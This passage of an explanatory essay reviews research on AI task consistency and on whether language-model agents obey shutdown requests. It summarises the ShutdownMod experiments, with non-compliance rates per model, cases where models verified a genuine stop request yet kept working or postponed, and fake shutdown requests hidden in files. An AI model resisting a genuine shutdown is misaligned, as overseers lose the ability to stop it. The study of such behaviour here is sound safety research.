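The research also dates from the summer of 2025, and models have since become much better at long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. In its earlier results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

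Suppose a 20-hour task consists of 20 one-hour steps, all of which have to go right. A model that succeeded at each step half the time would finish about one task in a million. To finish half of its tasks, it would need to succeed at 96.6% of the steps, or notice and correct its mistakes. Real tasks don't divide this neatly, but models that can complete longer and longer tasks must be getting more consistent in practice.

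This matters for the prediction about power because one of Carlsmith's conditions is that an AI later behaves consistently enough to carry out its plan. Hägele's finding is compatible with METR's, because longer work can make a larger share of a model's failures random even while the model fails much less often at work of any given length.

Models have improved most clearly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and they are weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, compared with 23% and 13% in March. The agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) but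 much worse at launching them (35%). A model may therefore be able to follow a plan in one kind of work but not in another.

### Do models stop when told to?

Several groups, including Schlatter and colleagues (2026), had already studied whether models resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod*, by a team that includes Thornley (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), presents a way to test this during almost any task. The team takes a record of an AI agent at work, cuts it off partway through, inserts a request to shut down, and sees what a model does next.

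One experiment tested how seven models respond to a request to stop. It used 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (programming problems), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (real conversations with software developers). With six versions of the request and ten insertion points, there were 63,000 tests in total. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator.

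The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In a smaller set of tests on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the models had no way to check the request. The table gives the percentage of requests each model did not follow.

| | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
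| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

When there is no check that a shutdown request is genuine, much of the non-compliance may be sensible caution, because an agent that obeys any message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake shutdown requests in files the models had to read, Gemini stopped for 26, Grok for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

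Some models, however, checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine, and still did not stop, so doubt about the sender cannot explain every case. These cases make up 61% of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench, or roughly 0.9%, 0.2% and 0.4% of all tests, respectively.

Error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, would be a poor guide to how much this matters. If Qwen had the same 11.7% chance of carrying on after being told to stop in every Terminal-Bench test, 88% of its error would be variance, but it would still ignore about one stop request in nine.

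### What resistance by an inconsistent model would mean

If a model with inconsistent preferences reliably resisted shutdown, its designers could not count on inconsistency to keep it safe. It would resemble the agent that cycles among X, Y and Z but prefers all three to Off. Nobody has yet shown this in a real system, which would require measuring preference consistency and shutdown resistance in the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model that Wang et al. and Biyani et al. both tested, and it almost always stopped when it could check the request.

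The resistance observed so far is also not very consistent. Qwen was 13 times as likely to carry on in Terminal-Bench as in SWE-bench. On SWE-chat, it ignored 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its average rate there. This looks more like a drive that depends on context than a settled preference for staying on.

An instrumental incentive is one possible explanation for why models don't always comply with shutdown requests, since a model that has stopped cannot finish its task. Kimi once confirmed that a request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. On SWE-chat, about a quarter of the non-compliant responses put the task ahead of the request. Models complied most readily when they learned that someone had cancelled the task. A model with a preference for surviving, whether for its own sake or for some later project, would have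 had just as much reason to resist after the cancellation.

But training could produce much the same behaviour without any plan. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, which may teach them to go on to the next step whatever else happens. Most of the non-compliant responses on the two benchmarks were of this kind: the model simply issued another command for the task. On SWE-bench, about half included no reason. The stated reasons may not be the real ones. A separate AI model sorted them into categories.

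Some non-compliant responses were probably misunderstandings. In one case, Kimi was told that it had nearly used up its text budget and should stop, but it took this as a reason to work faster. In nearly a fifth of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. Models may also have behaved differently because they recognised that they were being tested, although independent judges found the tests based on real conversations harder to recognise.

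The models continued working, or asked to, which does not amount to seeking power. Continuing to fix a program is very different from copying oneself to another computer to avoid being switched off. On the two benchmarks, the researchers did not run the commands that the models issued.

Wang's results suggest a way to test whether a model resists interruption because of an incentive or a habit. Models prefer long creative tasks to long tedious ones, so researchers could interrupt them halfway through each kind. If a model resists in order to achieve a goal, it should resist less when compiling an alphabetical list than when writing crossword clues. If it has only learned to keep going, its resistance should differ little between the two tasks.
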